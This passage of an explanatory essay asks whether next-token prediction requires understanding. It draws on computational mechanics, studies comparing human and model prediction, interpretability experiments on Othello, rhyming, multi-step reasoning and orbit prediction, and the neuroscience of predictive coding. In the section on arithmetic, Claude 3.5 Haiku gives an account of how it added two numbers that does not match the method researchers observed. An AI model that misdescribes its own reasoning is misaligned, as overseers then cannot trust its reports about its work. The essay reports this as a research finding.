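Belief states depend on somebody's choice of hidden states, such as authors or settings. Computational mechanics, a branch of the study of random processes, avoids that choice. In *Computational Mechanics*, Shalizi and Crutchfield group together all past sequences that lead to the same predictions, and call each group a causal state. In the two-author example, "right, wrong" and "wrong, right" belong to the same causal state because they justify the same expectations about every later answer, while "right, right" belongs to another. *Taxonomy of Prediction* (2025) explains that a predictor built from causal states predicts as well as any that keeps the entire past, and stores less information than any other equally accurate predictor.

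This minimum can still be large. Even with only two possible authors, a predictor must distinguish eleven cases after ten answers, one for each possible number of correct answers from zero to ten. Each number leads to a different prediction because the answers never show for certain which author wrote the page.

Merging cases that lead to different predictions increases a predictor's loss. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (Hong, 2026) gives an exact formula for the increase, which is the average KL divergence between the right probabilities and the blended ones. KL divergence measures, in bits, how much worse predictions are when they use one set of probabilities and another is correct. If a predictor treats every page alike after two answers, the formula gives about 0.15 bits, the difference between the two losses on the third answer. But a predictor can drop any distinction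 that makes no difference to the next token without increasing its loss on that token.

The best predictor can leave out some distinctions without losing accuracy, and this matters for Sutskever's claim about underlying reality. If a third author used a calculator and mistyped 5% of the answers, and those errors looked just like A's, the best predictor would not need to distinguish pages written by a person doing mental arithmetic from pages written by a person with a machine. Despite the name, causal states need not correspond to real causes. According to *Causal blankets* (2020), they are sure to do so only when one observes the whole system, and otherwise they are simply the states that predict best. Text is a very partial record of the world, so its best predictor would need to capture a great deal about reality, but only the differences that leave a trace in the text.

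Having a belief state also doesn't amount to understanding. A ten-line program can carry out the two-author calculation, and nobody would say the program understands the authors. Predicting the professor's answer would require a far richer belief state, which is more tempting to call understanding.

### From the best predictor to an actual model

The theory describes only the best possible predictor. A trained network has a limited number of weights and learns from a limited amount of text, and its loss remains above the lowest possible value. The theory therefore doesn't guarantee that any particular model has belief states, though researchers have found them in some small trained networks.

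Suppose that one token in ten thousand is an answer to a sum on an unsigned page. If inferring the author reduces the loss on each of those tokens by 0.15 bits, the average loss over all the text falls by 0.000015 bits per token. The same weights might reduce the loss more by capturing how lawyers number their clauses. A network that used them for the clauses would then be the better predictor overall, even though it could not tell A from B.

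Having a limited number of weights can also lead a network to learn real structure. A table of every sum of two four-digit numbers needs 81 million entries, while the method children learn at school fits on a page. If the training text contains many different sums, a network could save a lot of space by learning the method. Whether a limited network learns a piece of structure therefore depends on how much space the structure saves across the whole text and how hard it is to find and compute.

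Data are limited too, since a document can contain only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences of even three tokens. If every document followed its own arbitrary rules, a transformer could learn them no faster than a program that counts sequences. Kong and colleagues therefore assume that documents share a general linguistic pattern and that each document's context follows regular rules. Under these assumptions, they prove an upper limit on a transformer's expected error, which depends on the size of the network and vocabulary and on the number and length of the documents. They describe their model of text as a starting point for analysis, and it can't show how well an actual network has learned from human writing.

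What it takes to predict a text also depends on whether the text shows its intermediate steps. *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (Malach, 2023) studies predictors that only add up weighted contributions from the earlier tokens. In a single step, such a predictor cannot even determine whether exactly one of two inputs is true. Yet Malach proves that it can learn to approximate any function a computer can calculate efficiently, given a suitable training text that spells out the intermediate steps. The predictor then writes out these steps itself and uses each one to find the next. In an experiment, a somewhat more complex network with 775 million weights learned to multiply four-digit numbers from worked examples. It had no attention, the mechanism by which a transformer combines information from different tokens.

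Malach's theorem undermines the idea that next-token prediction confines a system to shallow tasks. It gives Hinton less support, because it assumes training text that shows every step. When the text gives only the question and the answer, no method can efficiently learn every function the theorem covers. Many human texts leave out the steps. Yudkowsky points out that people spend hours on passages that a model has to predict with a fixed amount of computation per token, and their drafts and false starts rarely appear in print.

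Yudkowsky had called it "naked mathematical truth" that the task of GPT models is harder than being a human. Kulveit agrees that the task has no ceiling at human intelligence, but he answers that the human task has no ceiling either, since brains partly work by predicting what the senses will report. His main objection is that neither people nor models attempt perfect prediction. They have limited resources for reducing their errors, and we can't infer much from the loss alone about how a system will use them. Some people try to predict winning lottery numbers, and the difficulty of that task doesn't show that they have remarkable powers. Yudkowsky replied that he had only meant to reject the argument that models trained on human text can't become more capable than the people who wrote it.

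Another commenter in the same discussion imagined a game of rock paper scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but in encrypted form. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, so the game is in a sense harder than proving a famous theorem. But a player who ignores the encrypted message and chooses at random still wins a third of the time. So the difficulty of perfect play is evidence of a player's ability only if we know how close to perfect the player comes.

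Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, asks whether a model does its most useful thinking in order to predict what a person would say, or by predicting what a person would say. This can't be determined from the loss. He compares asking a model directly how a news story will turn out with having it predict the words of a person who reasons about the story step by step. If the second forecast is better, part of the model's ability comes from having learned to reproduce useful steps of human thought, which lead to correct conclusions for the same reasons as when people take them. Christiano thinks each way is better in some respects. He expects that a sufficiently good predictor would have little need to copy human steps, but that AI could transform the world well before any model predicts that well, so the question remains empirical.

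His distinction also affects the dismissal. If a model reaches a sound conclusion by predicting what a careful person would write next, then predicting text is part of how it reasons, so the fact that it predicts text can hardly prove that it doesn't reason.

Hinton's phrase "that's the only way" assumes that no method could predict text as well as actual models do without understanding it. He would have to prove this, and the theory of the best predictor isn't enough to do so. In *I disagree with Geoff Hinton regarding "glorified autocomplete"* (2023), a contributor to a Columbia University statistics blog describes spending a lot of time in research meetings doing "glorified autocomplete" in the style of a well-trained chatbot. If an expert can give a fitting reply out of habit, the reply is weak evidence of fresh thought. But experts usually acquire such habits by learning to understand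 their subject, so the example doesn't show that a system could do as well without ever understanding anything.

Hinton has since given a different reason. According to Research & Development World, he told a conference that large models are "not just autocomplete" because they use a network of many layers to predict the next word from the features of the words in the context. Researchers can check this claim about the mechanism by examining the network. Sutskever has become more guarded about what training achieves. In a second interview with Patel, in November 2025, he suggested that models generalise inadequately, which might help explain why they do better on tests than in real use. He was discussing models after reinforcement learning, so he wasn't withdrawing his earlier argument. Still, a system that had grasped the reality behind its training text should cope fairly well with new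 cases.

### How well do people predict text?

People often judge how hard next-token prediction is by imagining themselves doing it. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) had 60 people try it, recruited from their laboratory's staff and advisers and from a Facebook group. Each participant guessed the next token in a random passage of web text, saw the right one and continued to the next.

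The players were right 29% of the time on average over 18,530 guesses. GPT-3 scored 56% on the same text, and GPT-Neo-125M, which has only 125 million weights, beat every player. Practice didn't help much, as the seven people who each made more than 500 guesses scored between 26% and 32%. In an earlier study by Ariel Goldstein's group, which used a podcast transcript, 50 people scored 28% and GPT-2 scored 36%.

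The players may have been at a disadvantage because tokens are unfamiliar units. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap became much smaller. They could not tell whether it shrank because the players had struggled with fragments or because the filter had removed many rare names, which models know better than people do.

Counting correct guesses also ignores the probabilities a model gives to all the other tokens. Shlegeris and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment to estimate people's perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the average loss in bits. A perplexity of 16 corresponds to a loss of 4 bits, the same as choosing blindly among 16 equally likely tokens. Nobody can state probabilities for 50,000 tokens at each position, so the 54 participants saw two candidates, the true next token and one that GPT-2 had generated, and rated how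 likely each was to be the true one. The researchers used 1,640 of these comparisons to estimate the probability that people implicitly gave to the true token.

People had a higher perplexity than every model in the comparison, including a toy network with two layers and 14 million weights. A higher perplexity means worse predictions. This estimate is rougher than the count of correct guesses because it covers only 120 positions in the text and assumes that all participants had the same probabilities in mind. Part of the gap may be due to some participants finding the scoring hard to understand, and to people generally being bad at putting numbers on their uncertainty.

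These models are now several generations old, so the comparison is dated. But it is still a good reason not to judge the task by one's own guesses, since people tend to remember the easy cases and the players were wrong about seven times out of ten.

The results are also awkward for Hinton. People write far more coherent text than GPT-2 did, yet they predict text worse than models of its size. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a model has to learn everything that could help it guess the next token, including many features that don't affect whether a text is coherent. It can therefore predict better than people on average by knowing a huge number of small regularities. If predicting better than people required a system to understand what is being said, GPT-2 would have understood Piper's question about the president in 1880 better than she did, but it replied with invented history. Hinton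 can answer that GPT-2 was not yet really good at prediction. But then predicting better than people doesn't make a model good enough, and he needs some other way to tell when one is.

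## What have models been found to compute when they predict?

Researchers can look inside a language model to study how it arrives at its predictions, which the loss can't show. As the model processes a token, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Since the weights stay fixed while the model processes text, any record of that text must be in the activations.

### Reading and changing

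Researchers usually read the activations by training a probe, a small program that uses them to predict some fact, such as whether a chess square is occupied. If the probe is accurate on new cases, the activations contain that information. But a network can contain information without using it. A passenger can estimate a car's speed from the wind noise, but muffling the noise won't slow the car. A complicated probe may also compute the fact from other information in the activations, since even a network with random weights preserves some information about its input.

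In an intervention, researchers keep the input text the same but change the network's activations partway through the computation, then let it finish. If they alter the internal record of one fact and the output changes to match, the network was using that record. This is stronger evidence than a probe provides because it tests cause and effect. However, the change may disturb more than the researchers intended, or put the network into a state that no text would produce. Almost any damage will make the output worse, so a convincing intervention has to produce a particular new answer that the researchers predicted.

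### A board reconstructed from moves

In the board game Othello, two players place black and white discs on 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer on lists of moves without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. Each of the 60 squares where a player can move had its own token.

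The network was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. In games it had not seen, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained copy. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any of the games that began with it. That copy's error rate was still only 0.02%.

They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The best probe, itself a small neural network, was wrong on 1.7% of squares, while the same kind of probe was wrong on about 26% when it read a network with random weights. Linear probes, which only add up weighted activations, were wrong on more than 20% of squares. But Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that a linear probe works on the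 same network if it is trained to detect whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, rather than whether it is black or white. A probe can therefore fail because researchers have described the information in the wrong terms.

To intervene, Li and colleagues adjusted the network's activations until the probe's output for one square changed, for instance from white to black. They repeated the adjustment in successive layers because later layers tended to restore the original board. Then they compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. Over 1,000 positions, the predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 if the intervention had not affected them.

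For another 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach, the average was 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59. No training game could have contained these positions, so the network can't have memorised what follows them. It has a world model in the modest sense that an internal state tracks the board and affects the output.

### Belief states in small networks

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues looked inside networks for the belief states that an ideal predictor would have. They generated text from sources with known hidden states, so they could calculate the correct belief state after every sequence.

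One source had three hidden states and produced sequences from an alphabet of three letters. A belief state for this source consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so it can be drawn as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty that the source is in a particular state. The theory predicts that these points form a fractal. Shai and colleagues found the same fractal when they fitted a linear map from the network's 64 activations to the triangle. It emerged gradually during training, and it persisted when they fitted the map on 20% of the sequences and tested it on the rest. It disappeared when they shuffled which belief state belonged to which sequence.

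Another source repeatedly produced two random binary digits followed by a third, which was 1 if the first two differed and 0 if they matched. No two digits in this text are correlated, so a table of which pairs tend to occur together would be useless for predicting it. The source also has 36 belief states, many of which give the same probabilities for the next digit but different ones for later digits. A network that tracked only next-digit probabilities could merge these states, but the trained network kept them apart. Shai and colleagues found that distances between the network's internal states matched distances between belief states with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit, but matched differences in next-digit probabilities with an R² of only 0.31.

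Training on the next token therefore led the network to keep information about tokens further ahead. These results come from reading the activations, so they are weaker evidence that the network uses what it stores than the Othello intervention is.

### Rhymes and line breaks

Nobody can list the hidden states behind ordinary human writing, so researchers who study large assistants have to look for particular computations. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. They separated the model's activations into features, patterns that each respond to something recognisable, such as a word or an idea. Before the model began the second line, features for possible rhymes such as "rabbit" were already active. These features then made "like" more probable in the middle of that line, setting up a comparison with a rabbit. When the researchers suppressed the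 "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line leading up to "habit".

The researchers also activated the features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", the model had originally written "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" active, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", so the intervention changed the whole line. In another poem, the model ended the second line with "helpful and green", even though the first line ended in "Claude", which doesn't rhyme with "green".

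A model that writes one token at a time can therefore prepare for words several tokens ahead. That makes sense for a model trained to predict verse, since a poet's choice of rhyme affects the words before it.

The same research found features that work across languages. The researchers asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. When they replaced its internal representation of "small" with that of "hot", taken from an English prompt, the model gave the opposite of "hot" in the language of the original prompt. According to Anthropic, the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

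To predict line breaks in a document with lines of a fixed width, a model has to estimate how many characters the current line contains and whether the next word will fit. It receives tokens of varying length and isn't told how long they are. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the character count as a position on a curve.

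One can picture the possible counts as beads on a coiled wire. Neighbouring counts stay close, distant ones are easy to tell apart, and everything fits into a few dimensions. On a short straight wire, 40 and 45 would be so close that the network could easily confuse them. A separate direction for every count would take many dimensions and lose the fact that 40 comes just before 41. The network has a similar curve for the width of the line, and it rotates one curve relative to the other so that they align when the line is nearly full.

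*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) later provided support for the link between the curve and the behaviour. Before further training, a model misplaced its line breaks by 13.5 characters on average. Training its activations to follow an idealised coil reduced the error to 7.3, while training the model directly on line breaking reduced it to 4.6. But training the activations to encode the count without prescribing a coil reduced the error almost as much as the coil did, to 7.9. So encoding the count matters, but the exact shape of the encoding may matter less. The coil also described the original model's activations well only for lines of familiar length, with an R² of 0.69 for counts from 20 to 150 but 0.18 when the range extended to 300.

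### Steps that never appear in the text

Many questions need an intermediate step. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a person would normally think of a spider first. A model might do the same, or it might get the same right answer because it has learned that "legs" and "webs" tend to occur near "8".

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed a way to tell them apart in Anthropic's models. For each token in the vocabulary, they looked for a direction in the activations that makes the model more likely to produce that token, either immediately or later. Their calculation starts from

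*J* = average of ∂*h*(final) ÷ ∂*h*(layer)

where *h* stands for the activations, so that *J* measures how a small change in a given layer carries through to the last one. They average over 1,000 prompts to find what a direction generally does, and then convert the result into scores for words. This gives a ranked list of words that the model is disposed to produce, including words it never writes.

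On the spider question, "spider" appeared in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. The prompt still mentioned webs, so an association between "webs" and "8" can't fully explain the result. Across 50 similar questions, such swaps produced the predicted new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

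Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers directly, to check whether the "spider" direction just contained a trace of "8". Swaps of the intermediate concept had to happen earlier in the network than swaps of the answer to take effect, which suggests that the model used the concept before it had computed the answer.

The researchers also tested whether different parts of the network use the same representation. Replacing "France" with "China" inside the network changed the answers about the country's capital, language and continent, as expected if all three depend on one shared representation. But in 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, these swaps succeeded only 76 times, or 101 times at double strength. They worked best for countries and badly for number words. Either the models handle small numbers in some other way, or the method is applied in the wrong place.

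The study repeated the rhyme experiment with this new method. For a couplet beginning "The soldier marched into the night", Sonnet 4.5 had prepared "fight" and ended the second line with "coming fight". When researchers swapped the prepared word for "light", the model wrote "morning light", so the planned rhyme again affected the word before it.

Another experiment shows that finding information in a model's activations with a probe isn't enough to establish that a task depends on it. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in Spanish, and the word "Spanish" was readable in the activations whatever the task. They then swapped it for "French". This changed the model's answer when they asked which language the passage was in, and when they asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still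 wrote in fluent Spanish.

The model also handled character counts differently when reporting them than when using them. When it had to state the length of a line, swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed its answer from 46 to 65. When it only had to continue the text with suitable line breaks, no number words were readable and the swap had no effect. The model evidently uses one form of the count to break lines and produces a separate form, which it can report, when asked.

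These results come from a company studying its own models, and the method covers only concepts that have a single token. The work has received some outside scrutiny. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) describe several rounds of questions to the team, which changed the report partly in response. *J-Space*, a blog post on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model and stresses that the findings don't show whether Claude has subjective experiences, a question the study leaves open.

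### Good predictions without Newton

Astronomers could use Kepler's ellipses to predict the positions of the planets before Newton explained their orbits with a law of gravitation. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer trained to predict orbits would also learn Newton's law. They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million weights on the planets' positions, writing each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens. Its predictions were excellent, with an R² above 0.9999.

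Vafa and colleagues trained the network a little further on a new task and examined how it generalised, rather than looking for forces in its activations. They reasoned that a system that had learned Newtonian mechanics should need only a few examples to learn to predict another Newtonian quantity. For our own solar system, they gave it the true force at 1% of the points, and it predicted the rest poorly.

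They then trained it on force magnitudes from thousands of systems and had a program search for the formula that best described its predictions. Newton's law is

*F* ∝ *m*₁*m*₂ ÷ *r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses and *r* is the distance between them. The program found a different wrong formula for each of five samples. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), in which distance plays no part at all. A simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time, so the examples contained enough information.

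Vafa and colleagues also tested networks trained on Othello. They gave each board an arbitrary label, trained a network on a few examples, and checked whether it gave the same label to different sequences of moves that lead to the same board. The transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 on this test, where 1 is perfect, and an untrained one scored 0.71. The trained transformer also did worse than the untrained one at telling different boards apart. It tended to confuse boards that allow the same next moves, which suggests that it had learned little more about the board than it needed to predict a legal move.

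This result need not conflict with Li and colleagues' because the two studies tested different things. Li and colleagues' intervention shows that a network uses its internal board to predict moves, while Vafa and colleagues tested whether it relies on that board when it learns something new. The internal board is also less complete than the probe's accuracy suggests. If a probe is right about 98.3% of squares and its errors are independent, it will get all 64 right only about a third of the time. Training did help with one new task, as the trained transformer learned to state which player had more discs with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for the untrained one.

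In an earlier study, *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa and other colleagues found a similar gap with street maps. They trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in New York. The models almost always proposed turns a driver could make, but the map implied by their directions contained streets that don't exist, and the models often failed when given detours. A model can give good directions on familiar routes without a consistent map, and this flaw becomes obvious only when conditions change.

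In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) dispute the explanation of the orbit result and trace part of the failure to the tokens. Each of the 7,000 coordinate tokens begins training with random numbers, so the network has to learn that neighbouring tokens stand for neighbouring places. Vafa and colleagues' network had learned this only roughly, so a circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud. A network can hardly compute a force that depends on distance without accurate distances.

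Liu and colleagues trained new networks on simpler orbits, using continuous coordinates and some added noise to stabilise the predictions. When the networks could use 100 past positions, probes recovered the measurements of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the forces less well (about 0.9). When the network was limited to the last two positions, the result reversed, and the R² for forces rose to about 0.999. They conclude that a long context favours Kepler's method and a short one favours Newton's.

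Their evidence comes only from probes, so it doesn't show that the network used the forces. The forces were also easier to compute, because every orbit had the same sun and the force depended only on the planet's position. And the network was predicting continuous coordinates rather than tokens. Still, the study shows that the original failure depended partly on how the researchers set up the task. The networks with a longer context also predicted better, because fitting an ellipse to many points is less sensitive to noise. Training on prediction therefore favoured fitting an ellipse, which describes the orbit correctly but doesn't explain it.

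Vafa and colleagues tried a small version of their force test on three general assistants, OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 450 positions from an orbit, with numbers for ten of them, and asked for the remaining numbers without mentioning that they were forces. Most of the answers were poor. The models' training data included a great deal about Newton, so the result suggests that they failed to identify where his law applied. The test covered only five solar systems and used models from 2025, so it is weak evidence about current systems.

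### Arithmetic by partial rules

Vafa and colleagues cite two other studies that found a "bag of heuristics", one in an Othello network and the other in language models doing arithmetic. Such a model gets its answer by combining many narrow rules, each covering some cases.

Anthropic's 2025 research found that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by two routes at once. One estimated that the sum was near 92. The other used a memorised fact, that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, its answer didn't match the method they had observed. It described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

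The model's rules for addition were more general than a list of memorised sums, though a sceptic could reasonably say that it had never learned what addition is. The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was also active in a table of astronomical observations, where the model had to predict the minute when a measurement ended. It was active in academic citations too, because the year of a journal's volume 36 depends on the year the journal began. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. The citation didn't contain a written sum, so the model had to detect that adding was useful there.

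A model can also use partial rules within an orderly procedure. When Gurnee and colleagues gave Opus 4.5 the problem (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, their method showed 21, then 42, then 49 becoming prominent in successive layers. The model may have used several partial rules to find each number, but it found the numbers in the order the problem requires.

### What the evidence does to the dismissal

The Othello network, trained only on prediction, computes legal moves even for boards that no game can reach. This refutes the broadest form of the dismissal, which assumes that any system that predicts text does so from shallow statistics about which words occur together. The evidence from Claude comes from a model closer to the systems people argue about, but Claude has also been through post-training, so one can't attribute everything inside it to next-token prediction.

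*Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (Borazjanizadeh and McClelland, 2025) makes the more careful claim that transformers rely "primarily" on surface statistics and fail to form globally consistent representations. One model that works out "spider" before answering 8 doesn't refute this. The invented streets and the inconsistent laws of gravity fit the claim well, though they come from small specialised networks. They also give a sceptic something to test, which the bare dismissal does not.

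The experiments also don't settle whether models understand. A thermostat has an internal state that tracks the temperature and controls the heating, but few people would say that it understands warmth. The "spider" representation does far more, since it can combine with a question about legs and presumably with many others. This is relevant to Hattiangadi and Schoubye's definition of an implicit belief as a system of internal representations that correspond to things. The swaps show that a model has internal states that play some of the role of beliefs about spiders. They can't settle the philosophical question of whether these states are about spiders or only about the word and its connections to other words.

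How much a prediction depends on such states varies greatly with the task. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active word directions at each position, over a range of middle layers, but spared the words the model was about to write. With the widest range, Sonnet 4.5 could answer almost none of the two-step questions, and its translations and sonnets became worse than those of the smaller Haiku 4.5. Yet it classified the sentiment of a text and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, and at most positions in ordinary text its predictions changed much less than they did on the two-step questions. The predictions that did change often required it to infer something about the context, such as a botanist's nationality from the name of a species. So a critic who calls a model's work shallow may be nearly right about some tokens but wrong about others.

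## Are people predictors too?

The dismissal treats prediction as something that sets language models apart from people. Scott Alexander denied this in February 2026 in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He was answering readers of Piper's article who had insisted that later training only adds layers to a machine that basically runs on next-token prediction. He thinks they confuse levels of explanation, and argues that a person is also a predictor, of the next piece of sensory information, on exactly the levels where a model is a next-token predictor.

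### Four levels

Alexander begins with the processes that produced humans and language models. Evolution selected human genomes for survival and reproduction, while AI companies design models to make money. Neither could build in everything a person or model would need to know. A genome can't contain the vocabulary of someone's native language or what their mother looks like, and engineers can't write down an answer to every question. So both produced systems that learn.

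A language model learns by predicting the next token. Alexander compares this to predictive coding, a theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and changes its connections to predict better. He calls the two very close analogues, though not exact ones.

This learning produces a world model. The best way to predict the sights, sounds and pain that follow an encounter with a tiger is to know things about tigers, such as that they often pounce. People experience this knowledge as ordinary thought. Alexander suggests, while admitting that he is oversimplifying, that children learn addition partly because only addition correctly predicts what the teacher will say after "three plus three is". But someone doing a sum just carries the one, without feeling that they are predicting anything. Alexander expects the inside of a language model to look like a world model too, and not like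 a series of guesses about which tokens often occur together.

The lowest level consists of mechanisms that nobody would have guessed. Alexander's example from language models is the coiled curve that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to count characters. The closest human equivalent he could find is a doughnut-shaped pattern in the activity of brain cells that track location. People never notice this pattern in themselves, and nobody could have discovered the curve by asking Claude about it.

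This is a good answer to anyone who describes people by their thoughts and models by their training. But Alexander's levels leave out the form of the output. A language model outputs probabilities for the next token, while a person who speaks doesn't output a forecast of their next sensation. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten made a related point, that people also generate words and evaluate them before saying them. So the model is a predictor on at least one level where the person isn't. This difference doesn't justify dismissing the model as merely predicting text, because the form of the output doesn't tell us how the network computes it.

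His claim about world models also needs evidence for each task. For instance, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 using partial rules rather than carrying the one. Some people may add in a similar way, but that also needs to be tested by experiment.

### Next-child producers

Alexander argues that a training objective doesn't dictate what a system thinks about, and he compares training with evolution. Everything about people is a result of what helped their ancestors to reproduce, yet people don't think about reproduction when they solve a maths problem. A monk can take a vow of celibacy even though evolution optimised his brain for having children. It would be silly to conclude that people don't really think because they are just survival-and-reproduction machines.

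Hussain and colleagues make the same comparison, which they call facetious, by describing people as "just next-child producers". The comparison is a counterexample to the principle that a simple objective always yields a simple system. But a simple objective isn't evidence that a system thinks either, because the same evolutionary objective also produced bacteria.

Alexander says his comparison between next-token prediction and reproduction is "slightly off" because it mixes two levels. Reproduction is the goal of the process that designed people, so it corresponds to a company's profit. Next-token prediction corresponds to the prediction of sensations. He keeps the comparison because he thinks it is easier to teach to people who haven't yet heard that the brain predicts.

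Hussain and colleagues concede that the environment in which people evolved was potentially richer than online text and included competition for resources. They say this environment, together with a complex nervous system, may have led to intermediate goals that favour thought more than next-token prediction does. But they add that a model could acquire useful intermediate goals in another way, and cite research suggesting that some trained networks already run a kind of optimisation of their own to make predictions. The counterexample still holds despite these differences, but they are reasons not to infer that prediction must have had the same effect on models as evolution had on people.

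### What predictive coding claims

Once Alexander has corrected his analogy, the human side of it depends on a theory in neuroscience. *Predictive coding in psychopathology* (2026) describes the brain, according to this theory, as constantly forming hypotheses about the causes of what it senses. Higher areas send predictions down to lower ones, and the lower areas send back prediction errors, the mismatches between what the higher areas predicted and what arrived. Higher areas then revise their hypotheses. In a much simplified form, the revision is

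new estimate = old estimate + *k* × (signal − prediction)

where *k* is larger when the signal is reliable. Suppose you expect bath water to be at 36 degrees and your hand reports 40. With *k* at 0.5 your new estimate is 38 degrees. If you are wearing a thick glove, *k* might be only 0.1, and the estimate rises to just 36.4. The theory also says that the brain uses these errors to learn, by changing its connections so that later errors are smaller.

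Researchers first proposed predictive coding to explain some puzzling responses in the visual system. According to *Ontology-constrained multi-LLM scoring of hypothesis support in the predictive processing literature*, researchers have since extended it to perception in general, learning, movement and psychiatric disorders, and it is no longer clear what counts as rigorous support for it.

People use the theory to make claims of very different strength. A modest claim is that the brain predicts some of its input. A stronger one is that people predict upcoming words as they listen, and a different one is that the brain learns mainly by reducing its prediction errors. Alexander's argument depends on the claim about learning, but most of the experiments with language models concern listening and reading.

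### Does the brain predict the next word?

An unexpected word produces a stronger electrical response in the brain about 400 milliseconds after the word begins. Researchers now measure how unexpected a word is by its surprisal, the same quantity as a language model's loss on a single token. *Linguistics and human brain*, a review, reports that surprisal reliably predicts brain responses to language. But a response that follows the word might come from the effort of fitting it into the sentence rather than from a prediction made beforehand. *Toward a Neurobiologically Plausible Model of Language-Related, Negative Event-Related Potentials* endorses the view that comprehension probably involves both.

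Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021), in *The neural architecture of language*, compared the internal activations of 43 language models with brain recordings from people who read or heard the same sentences. They fitted a linear map from each model's activations to the recordings and tested it on held-out sentences. The best model, a large version of GPT-2, accounted for nearly all the explainable variation in two of three datasets and about a third in the other.

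The word "explainable" matters here because brain recordings are very noisy. Schrimpf and colleagues estimated that even an ideal model would reach a correlation of only 0.32 with the recordings in the dataset they gave most weight, so a model that reaches 0.32 gets a perfect score.

More importantly, they found that models that were better at predicting the next word also matched the brain better (a correlation of 0.44), while performance on other language tasks showed no such relationship. They took this as strong evidence that the brain's language system is optimised for prediction. Yet models with random weights also matched the brain well above chance, so some of the match doesn't come from learning to predict.

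Antonello and Huth (2024) offered another explanation in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* Training on prediction may be just one good way to discover features of language that are useful for many purposes, and the brain may use similar features for other reasons. They tested 97 sets of representations, taken from language models, translation systems and simpler tools, against brain scans of five people listening to podcast stories. As in the earlier work, representations that were better for predicting the next word matched the brain better, with a correlation of 0.85. But the match to the brain also had a correlation of 0.86 with how well a representation could be used to reconstruct all the others, which they used as a measure of general usefulness.

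They then measured how well each representation could reconstruct one from an English-to-German translation system. This score had a correlation of 0.78 with how well the representation matched the brain. The reasoning that took prediction to be the brain's purpose would also imply that people listen to English in order to translate it into German, a language none of the five participants spoke fluently.

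Antonello and Huth also compared layers within GPT-2. The last layers contain the most information about the next word, so if the brain represents such predictions, these layers should explain something about its activity that earlier layers miss. But the match with brain activity peaked 60% to 80% of the way through the network and then fell sharply. In the smaller of two versions, the last layer explained nothing significant beyond what the ninth of its twelve layers did.

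A supporter of predictive coding can answer that the brain predicts ideas rather than exact words. Caucheteux, Gramfort and King (2023), in *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain*, used scans of 304 listeners to test whether the brain predicts over several timescales at once. Their earlier *Long-range and hierarchical language predictions in brains and algorithms* (2021) reported that the highest language areas forecast the most distant and most abstract content. Antonello and Huth find prediction of ideas quite plausible, but they want its supporters to say what result would count against it. If the brain predicts ideas, its task differs noticeably from a language model's.

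### Signals before the word

More direct evidence would be a trace of a word in the brain before the person hears it. *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models* (Goldstein, Zada and colleagues, 2022) looked for such a trace in nine epilepsy patients with electrodes on their brains. The patients listened to a half-hour podcast and were not told to predict anything. Lists of numbers representing each word's meaning predicted brain activity better than chance up to 800 milliseconds before the word began.

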